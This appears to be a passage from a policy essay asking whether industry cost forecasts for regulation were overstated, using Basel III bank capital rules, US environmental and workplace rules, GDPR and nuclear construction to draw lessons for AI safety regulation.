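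Concern for reputation motivates companies most strongly to prevent everyday failures. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies can add their own safety training before competing for customers. Competition pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency but bargaining gives it only part of the gain.

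Tsoy's result suggests that competition does not always erode safety. It also supports placing some duties on the company that trains the AI model, even when its customers care about safety. In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum raises safety investment, although a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. But the analysis covers errors that more training data can reduce, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Travel agencies care about bad advice because their customers notice it, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against an attack on someone else's power grid.

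A catastrophe would still hurt the developer's reputation, and probably its competitors' too. Trout compares it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged public trust in the whole nuclear industry. Each developer would bear only part of the damage its own accident did to the industry, so each has too little reason to prevent one. Developers also have too little reason to fund safety research, because their rivals can use the results. Both problems give a developer more reason to prefer a rule that also binds its competitors.

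## What banks forecast and what happened

Basel III is the package of bank rules that central banks and regulators agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis. Its capital standard, settled in September 2010, requires a bank to have common equity of at least 7% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less than risky ones. Before the standard took effect, the banks' main lobby forecast that it would reduce economic output by about 3%, while the central banks forecast a reduction of about 0.2%.

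Most of the rule then took effect, so it is possible to check who was closer.

### Four forecasts on one scale

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represented more than 400 financial firms, was the most pessimistic. In the 2011 version of its forecast, it expected output in the United States, the eurozone, Japan, Britain and Switzerland to be 3.2% lower after five years and employers to create 7.5 million fewer jobs, according to HousingWire's *Regulatory reforms suspected dragging down economic growth*. The IIF expected banks to need $1.3 trillion of extra capital and to charge borrowers over 3.5 percentage points more, according to Euromoney's *Financial reform will hold back economic growth until 2016*. Its estimates included the effects of the other financial reforms of the time as well as Basel III.

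The official forecast came from the Macroeconomic Assessment Group, a team of modelers at central banks and regulators in 15 countries, including China. Its 2010 report, *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity*, gives the median of 97 model results. If banks raised their capital ratio by one percentage point over eight years, the largest loss of output, compared with no increase, would be 0.17%, almost nine years after the start. The group assumed that banks needed to raise their ratio by 1.3 points, from 5.7% to 7%, so it multiplied 0.17% by 1.3 to get a loss of 0.22%.

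*Macroeconomic Impact of Basel III* (Slovik and Cournède, 2011), published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, forecast that growth would be 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points a year lower if central banks did not act to offset the effect. The fourth forecast covered the period after the transition. It came from *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the standards. The paper assumed that banks would pass their whole cost on to borrowers and that shareholders would not accept a lower return on safer shares. A related working paper, *BASEL III*, gives a median permanent loss of 0.09% of output for each percentage-point increase in banks' capital ratios, and another 0.08% for the new rules on liquid assets.

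*Estimating the Costs of Financial Regulation* (Elliott and Santos, 2011), an early draft of a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares the IIF and OECD forecasts. The table here adds the other two forecasts and divides each predicted loss of output by the rise in lending rates expected to cause it.

| Forecast | What it covers | Rise in lending rates | Loss of output | Loss per point on lending rates |
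|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIF | All major reforms, 2011–2015 | 3.6 points | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| OECD | Basel III capital rules, after five years | 0.5 points | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Macroeconomic Assessment Group | 1.3 points of capital, after almost nine years | 0.2 points | 0.22% | 1.1% |
| Basel Committee, long run | One point of capital, permanently | 0.13 points | 0.09% | 0.7% |

The figures in the last column vary only by a factor of about two, and the IIF's is in the middle. Economists on both sides roughly agreed on how much damage more expensive loans do, but they disagreed about how much more expensive loans would get, with the IIF's figure 18 times the official one. This comparison is rough because the IIF's lending rate is a five-year average, while the official rate is for a single quarter and comes from only 53 of the 97 models.

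Elliott and Santos read the OECD result differently, as a rerun of the IIF's assumptions about banks through another model of the economy, which cut the loss from 3% to 0.75%. But their own table lists a rise in lending rates of about half a point for the OECD, so the OECD can't have used the IIF's assumption about the price of loans.

The estimates behind the official median also varied widely. In three-fifths of the models, the loss from one point of capital was between 0.07% and 0.30%, and in several it was above 0.50%. Much depended on whether central banks would cut interest rates in response. In models that included only the effect on loan prices, the median loss was 0.18% without a cut and 0.11% with one. Models in which banks also turned borrowers away gave slightly larger losses.

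### Why the banks expected such expensive loans

The IIF seems to have measured the cost from the low level of capital that banks held before the crisis. By 2010 that was the wrong starting point, because creditors and shareholders had just watched large banks fail and would have demanded more capital under any rules. Elliott and Santos objected that the IIF therefore blamed regulation for a change that the market was forcing on banks anyway. In the terms used earlier for AI, the IIF reported a total cost as if it were an incremental one.

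The IIF also assumed that investors would want much higher returns to buy so many new bank shares and bonds, and that banks could do little to cut their own expenses. Elliott and Santos disagreed on both points. The IIF also looked mainly at the first five years, while Elliott and Santos looked at the long run. Over the longer period from 2012 to 2019, the IIF's own forecast of lost growth fell from 0.6 percentage points a year to 0.2.

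In their finished study, Elliott and Santos (2012) estimated that the reforms would eventually add 0.28 percentage points to lending rates in the United States, 0.17 in Europe and 0.08 in Japan. Institutional Investor's *False Alarms About Regulation's Cost* gives the steps behind these estimates. For the United States, Elliott and Santos added 0.40 points for capital requirements, 0.22 for liquidity rules, and 0.07 for derivatives rules, taxes and fees. They then subtracted 0.20 points because investors would accept lower returns from safer banks, 0.15 for expense cuts and 0.05 for other adjustments.

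When banks and investors adapt, they therefore offset more than half of the gross cost. Estimating these offsets takes a good deal of judgment, especially the expense cuts, which Elliott and Santos simply set at 10% for American banks and 5% for European ones. The cuts also hurt some people, such as bank employees who lose their jobs. But even without any offsets, the American figure would be about 0.7 points, compared with the IIF's 4.7 points for the United States.

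Elliott had been an investment banker for about 20 years, mostly at JP Morgan. He told a reporter on a conference call that the low figure did not surprise him (transcript, Santos and Elliott 2012). He also warned that the study left out the cost of the transition, which could be high if many banks had to raise capital at once.

### What happened to capital, loans and growth

Banks ended up with far more capital than the official forecast had assumed. Large international banks had a common equity ratio of about 13% by the end of 2022. The Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2022* shows that ratios were then back above their pre-pandemic level. Part of the increase came from a surcharge that regulators added for the biggest banks in 2011. Banks also chose to hold more capital than the minimum. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of the macroeconomic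 impact of higher loss absorbency* (2011) raised the forecast loss to 0.34% of output to account for the surcharge.

The central banks' forecast was too low in one respect. A rise from 5.7% to 13% is about 7.3 points instead of 1.3, and at 0.17% of output per point, the loss would be about 1.2%, more than five times the headline figure but less than half of the IIF's. By the official method, this is an upper estimate of the rules' effect, because banks would have raised some of the capital without them.

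Growth figures can't show which forecast was right, because nobody observed how fast the economy would have grown without the regulation. The American economy grew by a little over 2% a year from 2011 to 2015. The IIF had forecast that regulation would take 0.6 percentage points a year off growth. That is consistent with the record if the economy would otherwise have grown by almost 3%.

The IIF made the same mistake in the other direction when its economist Philip Suttle argued that weak data in 2011 had vindicated the group's warnings. "Our calls were more accurate than the central banks," he said, as GlobalCapital's *Banks step up fight against ‘mad’ financial rules* reported. But 2011 was also the year of the European debt crisis, and most of the new capital standard had not yet taken effect, so growth that year, whether weak or strong, was poor evidence of whether his forecast was right.

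Lending rates are a better test. The IIF expected regulation to raise the rates American borrowers paid by an average of 4.7 percentage points between 2011 and 2015. In the Federal Reserve's survey of business lending, the gap between the rate on loans and the Fed's policy rate was about three points in 2010, and it narrowed over the next five years. If the forecast were right, banks without the new rules would have lent to companies at rates well below those they could get by lending to each other. Low interest rates don't explain the result, because the test uses the gap between rates rather than their level.

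Banks could instead have kept their prices down and refused more borrowers. There is little sign of that in the US totals, where bank loans to businesses rose from about $1.2 trillion in 2010 to almost $2 trillion at the end of 2015. In the euro area, bank lending to companies shrank between 2012 and 2014. The debt crisis there reduced both the supply of loans and demand for them, so the totals can't show how much of the fall came from capital rules.

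The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) tried to separate these causes by comparing banks that had to change a lot with banks that already met most of the standard. The first group raised their capital ratios more. Banks in general raised their ratios mostly by adding capital instead of shrinking. Their cost of debt and equity fell, especially at the banks that had started with the least capital. This supports the view that investors accept lower returns from safer banks, a view that Baker and Wurgler had questioned using older data. The Committee found "no robust evidence and only some indication" that the weaker banks' loans grew more slowly than their peers'.

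This is the most complete official study, but the Committee was judging its own rules. The study also compares banks with one another, so it would show no effect if Basel III made every bank lend 2% less. Most of the data stop in 2019, after years of low interest rates and stable growth, so the study provides little evidence of how the rules work when money is tight.

In 2019, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, similarly found no general harm to small firms' access to credit. But in some countries, the banks with the least capital had slowed their lending to small firms or tightened the terms, mostly for a limited time. The Board's 2021 review of the rules for very large banks also found no material fall in the supply of credit.

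### Studies that found real costs

The clearest evidence of damage comes from Europe. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, told the largest banks in each country to reach a core capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. The IIF had opposed a forced recapitalization a month earlier (Lawder 2011, *IIF urges withdrawal of bank capital surcharges*).

In each country, the Authority selected banks from largest to smallest until it had covered at least half of the national banking system. A medium-sized bank was therefore subject to the rule in a country with small banks but exempt in a country with large ones. Reint Gropp, Thomas Mosk, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix used this difference in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2019) to compare similar banks that were and were not subject to the rule.

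The banks under the rule raised their capital ratios by about 1.9 percentage points more than other banks. They did it by cutting their risk-weighted assets, including loans to companies and households, and added hardly any extra equity. Companies that depended heavily on these banks then grew their total assets by about 4 percentage points less than other companies, and they also invested and sold less.

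The banks could have spared these borrowers by selling shares, but they had only eight months to comply, in the middle of a debt crisis, when new shares would have sold at very low prices. The regulator had also set a capital ratio, which a bank can reach by shrinking its assets instead of raising capital. American regulators had avoided this problem in 2009 by telling ten large banks how many dollars of capital to raise, about $75 billion in all.

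A French study tested the effect of capital requirements in calmer conditions. Under Basel II, the previous accord, a bank's own risk model helped determine how much capital each loan needed, so two banks that lent to the same company could face different requirements. Henri Fraisse, Mathias Lé and David Thesmar compared such pairs of loans in *The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements* (2020). Because the borrower is the same, its demand for credit can't explain the difference in lending. A one-percentage-point increase in required capital reduced a bank's lending to the company by between 2.3% and 4.5%. An earlier draft of the paper had put the effect at around 10%.

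Even the published range is well above the official forecast, in which one extra point of capital reduced total lending by about 1.4%. The French results measure lending by individual banks, and a company that gets less from one bank can borrow more from another, so adding them up across all banks would exaggerate the total loss. But companies replaced only part of the credit they lost, and they also invested less and employed fewer people. The official models may have underestimated this harm to borrowers.

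Cuts in capital requirements also offer evidence of how the requirements affect lending. According to the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards*, temporary cuts supported lending during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments were supporting borrowers in many other ways at the time, so the Committee did not consider the evidence conclusive.

Some lending moved to firms the rules didn't cover. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), Rustom Irani, Rajkamal Iyer, Ralf Meisenzahl and José-Luis Peydró found that banks short of capital kept smaller shares of large American corporate loans, especially when a loan required a lot of capital. Investment funds and other non-banks bought what the banks gave up. In home loans, Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru found that the non-banks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.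 They attributed about 60% of that growth to heavier regulation of banks, of which capital rules were only one part, and about 30% to better technology.

This reduces the harm to borrowers, who still get their loans. The banks lose business, so their complaint about competitiveness was partly right. The public loses some of the safety the rules were meant to provide, because the risk has moved to lenders that regulators watch less closely. Irani and colleagues found that the prices of loans held by non-banks with unstable funding swung more during the 2008 crisis.

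### The cost of getting there and the cost that remains

Most of the harm in the European case came from the speed of the change. Speed also adds to the harm in the official models, though by less. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group estimated what would happen if banks made the same 1.3-point increase at three different speeds.

| Time banks take | Largest loss of output | When it comes | Growth lost per year until then |
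|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.29% | After 2½ years | 0.11 points |
| Four years | 0.25% | After 4½ years | 0.05 points |
| Eight years | 0.22% | After almost 9 years | 0.03 points |

On the eight-year path, output then recovers, and after twelve years it is 0.13% below where it would otherwise have been, with roughly 40% of the peak loss regained. A slow timetable reduces output less partly because banks can build up equity out of profits. Many banks moved faster than the rules required, partly to reassure investors, so the real path was probably closer to one of the upper rows.

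The benefit of fewer crises lasts, so it should be compared with the lasting cost of extra capital. The Basel Committee's long-run study estimated that cutting the yearly chance of a banking crisis by one percentage point is worth about 0.2% to 0.6% of output every year, depending on how long the damage from a crisis persists. At the Committee's estimated cost per point, three extra percentage points of capital would reduce output by about 0.27% a year. The benefit would match that cost if the extra capital cut the yearly chance of a crisis by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. Crises had occurred in the countries studied about once every 20 to 25 years, a yearly chance of 4% to 5%, so a reduction of that size is plausible for banks that start with little capital. It becomes harder to achieve as capital rises and crises become rare.

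An honest estimate of a rule's cost in its first few years can still mislead people about its permanent cost. The IIF's 3.2% figure covered the transition, and its longer-term forecast showed the economy recovering part of the loss.

### Foreign competition and the Basel "endgame"

In the 1980s, American and British regulators wanted banks to have more capital but feared losing business to Japanese banks, which operated with very little. That worry led to the first Basel accord, which set a common minimum for bank capital in 1988 without a treaty. Center Forward (2024), a Washington policy group, explains that the Basel Committee's standards are not legally binding and that each country's regulators have to put them into their own rules.

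Even the banks came to value global standards. When a Republican congressman attacked the Fed's role in global standard-setting bodies in 2017, the IIF (2017) published a defense of those bodies. Banks that operate in many countries gain from having one set of rules, and shared minimum requirements reduce the advantage of lightly regulated rivals.

Between 1998 and 2007, the UK regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised, while the London branches of foreign banks answered to their home regulators. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014) that when British requirements rose, the supervised banks cut their lending and the foreign branches replaced about a third of the cut. The fear of foreign competitors was justified, but most of the lost lending did not go to them.

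In 2011 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, called the new Basel rules "anti-American". American regulators then set stricter capital surcharges for their largest banks than Basel required. Over the following decade those banks took investment-banking business from European competitors, and JPMorgan earned a record profit of more than $58 billion in 2024. Europe's weak economy and negative interest rates explain much of the American banks' success, so it doesn't show that strict rules help a bank to compete, only that a country can impose them and keep its lead.

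The latest dispute is over the last part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 and bankers call the "endgame". In July 2023 US regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements at large banks by about 16%. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had said his plans would require an extra $2 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets, and that most banks already had enough capital to comply. Banks ran television advertisements warning that the proposal would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive, and complained that it went further than the European version. In September 2024 Barr offered to cut the increase for the largest banks to 9%, but regulators never issued that version.

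Other countries then delayed their rules. The Bank of England postponed its rules from January 2026 to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The EU applied most of its version in January 2025 but twice postponed the part on trading risks, eventually to January 2027, so that its banks would not face a stricter rule than their American rivals. A voluntary floor works only as long as each country expects the others to keep to it. The delays show that governments take the competitiveness argument seriously, but they don't measure the cost, because governments postponed the rules before seeing their effects.

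In March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies replaced the 2023 plan with three new proposals. The R Street Institute welcomed them in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Michelle Bowman, who voted against the 2023 proposal and now holds Barr's former post, leads the work. She argues that the existing requirements make banks hold too much capital against low-risk loans and have driven them out of the mortgage market, where their share of new loans fell from about 60% in 2008 to about 35% in 2023. In *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* (2026), Wiener expects the change to improve banks' returns on home loans and bring them back to the market. Bowman also told Congress that finishing the rules would let banks plan their capital with more certainty (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*,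 2026).

The mortgage argument is the best part of Bowman's case because the research on non-banks supports it. But it is an argument for setting the right capital requirement for mortgages, and does not by itself justify less capital overall. Barr, still a Fed governor, voted in June 2025 against loosening a related limit on the largest banks' borrowing. He expected them to hand much of the freed capital to shareholders instead of using it to support the government bond market. Admati, Pfleiderer and Seru cited the same kind of payouts in objecting to the 2026 proposals.

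On December 1, 2026, Bowman said the Fed should vote on the final Basel bank capital rule by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The Fed had already voted 6–1 in September to change its stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. It will average the results over two years and ask for public comment on the scenarios (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Any effect of this easing on lending will take years to measure.

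### How strongly the record supports "overstated"

The IIF forecast that lending rates for American borrowers would rise by more than the entire gap between business-loan rates and the Fed's policy rate. That forecast was far too high under any reasonable assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

The evidence on output is good but indirect. The IIF's forecast of a 3.2% loss depended on its forecast for lending rates. If rates rose by the 0.7 percentage points that Elliott and Santos found before offsets, the IIF's ratio of output to lending rates gives a loss of about 0.6%. Scaling the official estimate up to all the capital that banks eventually added gives a loss of about 1.2%. A loss near 3% would require a large effect through something other than the price of loans, and studies of lending volumes have found no effect that large outside the forced European recapitalization.

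The French and European studies found that the rules still had costs for particular companies, which lost credit and invested less, although the national total was small. The official forecasters also underestimated how much capital banks would add. They had helped design the policy and the IIF's members had to pay for it, so both groups had a stake in the forecasts.

Dividing an AI company's estimate by the ratio of the two forecasts, about 15 to 1, would be a mistake, because that ratio reflects one forecast by one lobby in an unusual decade. The OECD also calculated that central banks could cancel Basel III's whole effect on output by cutting interest rates by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, but no institution can do the same for an AI developer that has lost three months to a competitor.

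The IIF's forecast counted changes that banks would have made anyway and assumed that they had little room to adapt. Many people then quoted its estimate for the transition period as if it were permanent. These mistakes are more useful to know about than the size of the error, because an estimate of what a safety rule would cost an AI developer can contain the same ones. Anyone with access to the developer's assumptions can check for them before the rule takes effect.

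## How cost forecasts have fared in other regulated industries

The banks' forecast for Basel III was far too high, but it was only one lobby's estimate of one set of rules. Economists have compared forecast and actual costs for dozens of other rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace hazards. Government forecasts were too high more often than too low, and the industry forecasts that researchers have checked did worse. There are serious exceptions, including Europe's data-protection law, which resembles an AI rule more closely than a limit on factory emissions does because it covers software companies.

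### What the reviews found

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and realized costs for 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3. For the other 11, the forecast was either about right or impossible to judge.

For an earlier draft, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules with both a forecast by a competent agency and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an independent researcher. Several experts named rules for which no such evidence was found. The economists counted a forecast as accurate if the realized cost was within 25% of it or inside the forecast's own error range. Of the draft's 25 rules, the forecast of total cost was too high for 12, accurate for 5 and too low for 2, while the other 6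 lacked enough data.

Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were more accurate. The two main federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, overestimated the unit cost of six rules and underestimated it for six others. They overestimated total costs mostly because they expected the rules to remove more pollution than they did. For a 1972 asbestos rule, OSHA's consultant assumed that workers were breathing in much more asbestos than they were, which roughly doubled the forecast cost. A rule that removes less of a hazard than planned costs less, but its benefits are also smaller.

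These were all regulators' forecasts, and companies' own forecasts were usually higher. In 1994, California's air regulator expected the equipment for low-emission cars to cost $114 per car, while an industry estimate was $788. The regulator later found in a survey that the actual cost was $83. In 1997, the economist Hart Hodges looked at 12 rules, mostly using industry forecasts, and found that every forecast was too high, 11 of them more than double the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues objected that some of his "realized" costs were only later forecasts, and that he did not check how much pollution firms would have cut without the rules.

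Some companies, however, think regulators underestimate compliance costs. AGC's *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012), a statement by a construction trade association, claims that EPA does so consistently. The two sides may be measuring different things, since official forecasts leave out several kinds of cost that builders would notice.

Later reviews are more mixed. In 2005, the White House budget office reviewed 40 federal rules and found 16 cost forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, drew on nine new case studies and found only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. EPA (2014) reviewed its own record and concluded that its four case studies were too few to generalize from.

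Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and reached no general conclusion either. They could compare total costs with EPA's forecasts for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated the costs of two, and its forecast for the third was close. Their clearest finding was that companies complied with 10 of the 13 rules in different ways from those EPA had expected.

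Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argued that even if a large majority of forecasts turned out too high, that would not prove bias. If nine rules will cost $50 million each and a tenth will cost $550 million, but nobody can tell in advance which one, the best forecast for every rule is the average, $100 million. That forecast will be too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratio of forecast to realized cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is right on average, but the ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, for an average of 1.33.

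Simpson, an economist at EPA, then tested 18 rules from four countries by fitting a line to the data:

realized cost = −0.09 + 0.95 × forecast cost.

Unbiased forecasts would give an intercept of zero and a slope of one, and the estimates did not differ from those values by a statistically significant amount. With so few rules, the result would also be consistent with forecasts 20% too high. Individual errors were much larger than any average bias, since forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the realized cost to 11 times as much.

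For AI, the variation in forecast errors matters more than the average error. When a government issues hundreds of pollution rules, errors in its cost forecasts can cancel out, but frontier developers will face only a handful of rules, and one of them could be the rare expensive one.

### Cheaper methods, in numbers

The table gives forecasts and later estimates that Harrington and colleagues collected for six rules.

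| Rule and date | Forecast cost | Realized cost | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in workplaces, 1974 | $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | New production process |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernized to compete with imports |
| Lead in workplaces, 1978 | $150 million of investment | $20 million | Protective gear instead of cleaner air |
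| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Forecast overlooked an existing substitute |
| Water monitoring in Ontario, 1988 | C$43.6 million | C$50.9 million | Errors for separate industries partly cancelled out |
| Sulfur dioxide from power plants, first phase, 1990 | $450–860 million a year | $726–832 million a year | Cheaper cuts per ton, but heavy investment |

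In the early 1970s, doctors linked vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, to a rare liver cancer in PVC workers. OSHA proposed limiting the gas to one part per million in workplace air. Its own consultant called that limit infeasible, but OSHA adopted it anyway. Within a year, a company was selling a "stripping" process that removed leftover gas from the plastic, which reduced workers' exposure and improved production. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later estimated that the industry had spent about a quarter of the amount in the most credible forecast.

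The sulfur dioxide program is the most famous case, and its cost forecasts were too high, though by less than people often claim. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 gave power plants a limited number of allowances, each good for one ton of emissions. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions went as high as $1,500 a ton, but allowances traded for $75 in 1997 and about $150 a little later. By that comparison, the forecast was at least ten times too high. The economist Dallas Burtraw makes a fairer comparison, between a forecast allowance price of about $250 and an actual price of about $125.

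Scrubbers, which remove sulfur from a plant's exhaust, caught about 95% of it instead of the expected 80% to 85%. Engineers also learned to run older boilers on a mixture with 40% low-sulfur coal, when forecasters had assumed 5%. But Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part of the saving not to the allowance trading program but to the earlier deregulation of railroads, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from the West.

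The first phase's total cost was close to the official forecast, even though each ton was cheaper to remove than forecast, because some plants had built expensive scrubbers and many cut more than they had to and saved the allowances for later. The program is therefore evidence that industry exaggerated the cost, but only weak evidence that the government did.

Ontario's rule is the closest in the table to an AI reporting law because it required companies to monitor their wastewater but not to clean it. The regulator could forecast the cost by estimating how many tests firms would run and what each would cost. The actual total was only about a sixth above the forecast, although the forecast for metal mining was far too high and the one for electric power was only about half the actual cost. Forecasts for AI testing and reporting duties may also be reasonably accurate in total but very inaccurate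 for individual companies.

### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies may collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In 2012 the European Commission forecast that the law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, mainly because they would deal with one law instead of a different one in each country. Britain's Ministry of Justice expected a net cost to the United Kingdom of £100 million to £360 million a year.

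Later studies found costs well beyond paperwork. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store and estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. Nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also meant fewer successful apps. In the paper's model of the market, users' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

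In a 2018 draft comparing venture investment in Europe and the United States, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found about 18% fewer deals in Europe after the law took effect. The study covers only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng, uses records from a large cloud-computing provider. European companies cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American companies. The researchers would expect the same response to a 20% rise in the cost of data. Part of this reduction was intended, because the law was meant to make companies keep less personal data. The missing apps are harder to defend in that way, since some of them would have handled data responsibly.

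The GDPR is strong evidence that an official forecast can miss most of a rule's cost when the rule discourages people from starting new projects. Forecasters can survey existing companies about their legal bills, but they have no one to ask about apps that programmers decided not to write.

The GDPR covered even the smallest app developers, while California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies only to frontier developers. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model does not have to write the framework SB 53 requires. The GDPR also applied to American companies with European users, so being based in Europe did not by itself put European companies at a disadvantage to them in the European market.

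### Nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants are the standard example of safety regulation that made a technology too expensive to build. The US Energy Information Administration found in 1986 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times as much as forecast, excluding interest. During those years regulators kept adding requirements, some of which applied to half-built plants. They added many more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978.

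Regulation was only one cause. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made every delay expensive. The original forecasts came from people who wanted to build the plants and so had a reason to make them look cheap. Harrington and colleagues note that forecasts for railways, weapons and other public projects are usually too low for the same reason, whereas a company facing a rule it dislikes has an incentive to make compliance look expensive.

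Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising nuclear construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Regulation probably caused some of the soft costs as well, because inspections and redesigns keep expensive workers waiting.

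Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Costs fell over time in South Korea, which built the same few designs repeatedly, although the Korean figures came from the utility itself. Nuclear safety regulation therefore does not have to make costs rise as they did in the United States.

Nuclear construction rules resemble a power to block AI models more than a reporting duty. A utility that had to tear out finished pipework lost the money it had spent on it, and a developer would likewise lose the money it had spent on a training run if it then learned that it could not use the model. Regulators could reduce this risk by settling the tests before training begins, but they may not know which tests they need until they see what the model can do. That makes the problem harder to avoid in AI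 than in a plant built to a standard design.

### Whether industry moved abroad

Companies have long warned that environmental rules would send factories to countries with weaker rules. Adam Jaffe, Steven Peterson, Paul Portney and Robert Stavins reviewed the evidence in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and found little sign of a large effect on trade or on where companies built plants. Pollution control was a small part of most industries' costs, other rich countries had similar rules, and multinational companies often built modern, clean plants even where the law didn't require them.

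Later work with better data found larger effects in particular industries. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. They attributed more than half of the growth in trade volume in the 20 hardest-hit industries to rising regulatory costs. Earlier studies had missed this partly because the dirtiest producers had already left some industries, which made the remaining American firms appear to spend little on pollution control.

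*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, reviews the newer literature and concludes that a country that regulates first can lose some trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. These effects were small compared with those of transport costs, skilled workers and closeness to customers.

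Some of those factors would also discourage an AI developer from relocating, because it needs specialized engineers, large data centers and a lot of electricity, which are hard to move. But transport costs don't protect it, because a customer can switch to a foreign model over the internet in an afternoon. The environmental record is therefore more reassuring about developers relocating than about customers switching.

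### Whether rules make companies more inventive

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive by pushing them to find better ways of working. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995. Economists objected that a well-run company should have found any profitable improvement without a regulator's help.

Researchers now test a weak and a strong version of Porter's claim. The weak version, that rules increase the kind of innovation they call for, has good support. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in 2016 that Europe's carbon market raised low-carbon innovation among regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents.

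In the strong version, the innovation more than pays for the cost of the rule. Vinyl chloride and the oil refineries around Los Angeles look like partial examples. Eli Berman and Linda Bui found in 2001 that those refineries became more productive under very strict air rules while refineries elsewhere in the country did not. But in 2012 Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson studied data on hundreds of thousands of American plants and found that air-quality rules had cut the productivity of polluting plants by 2.6% to 4.8%. Dechezleprêtre and Sato also judged that the gains from innovation were usually too small to cover what regulated companies spent.

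An AI safety rule would therefore probably lead to more safety research and cheaper safety methods. That is a reason to expect the rule's cost to fall over time, but not to expect developers to profit from it.

### Where the errors come from, and which ones AI would repeat

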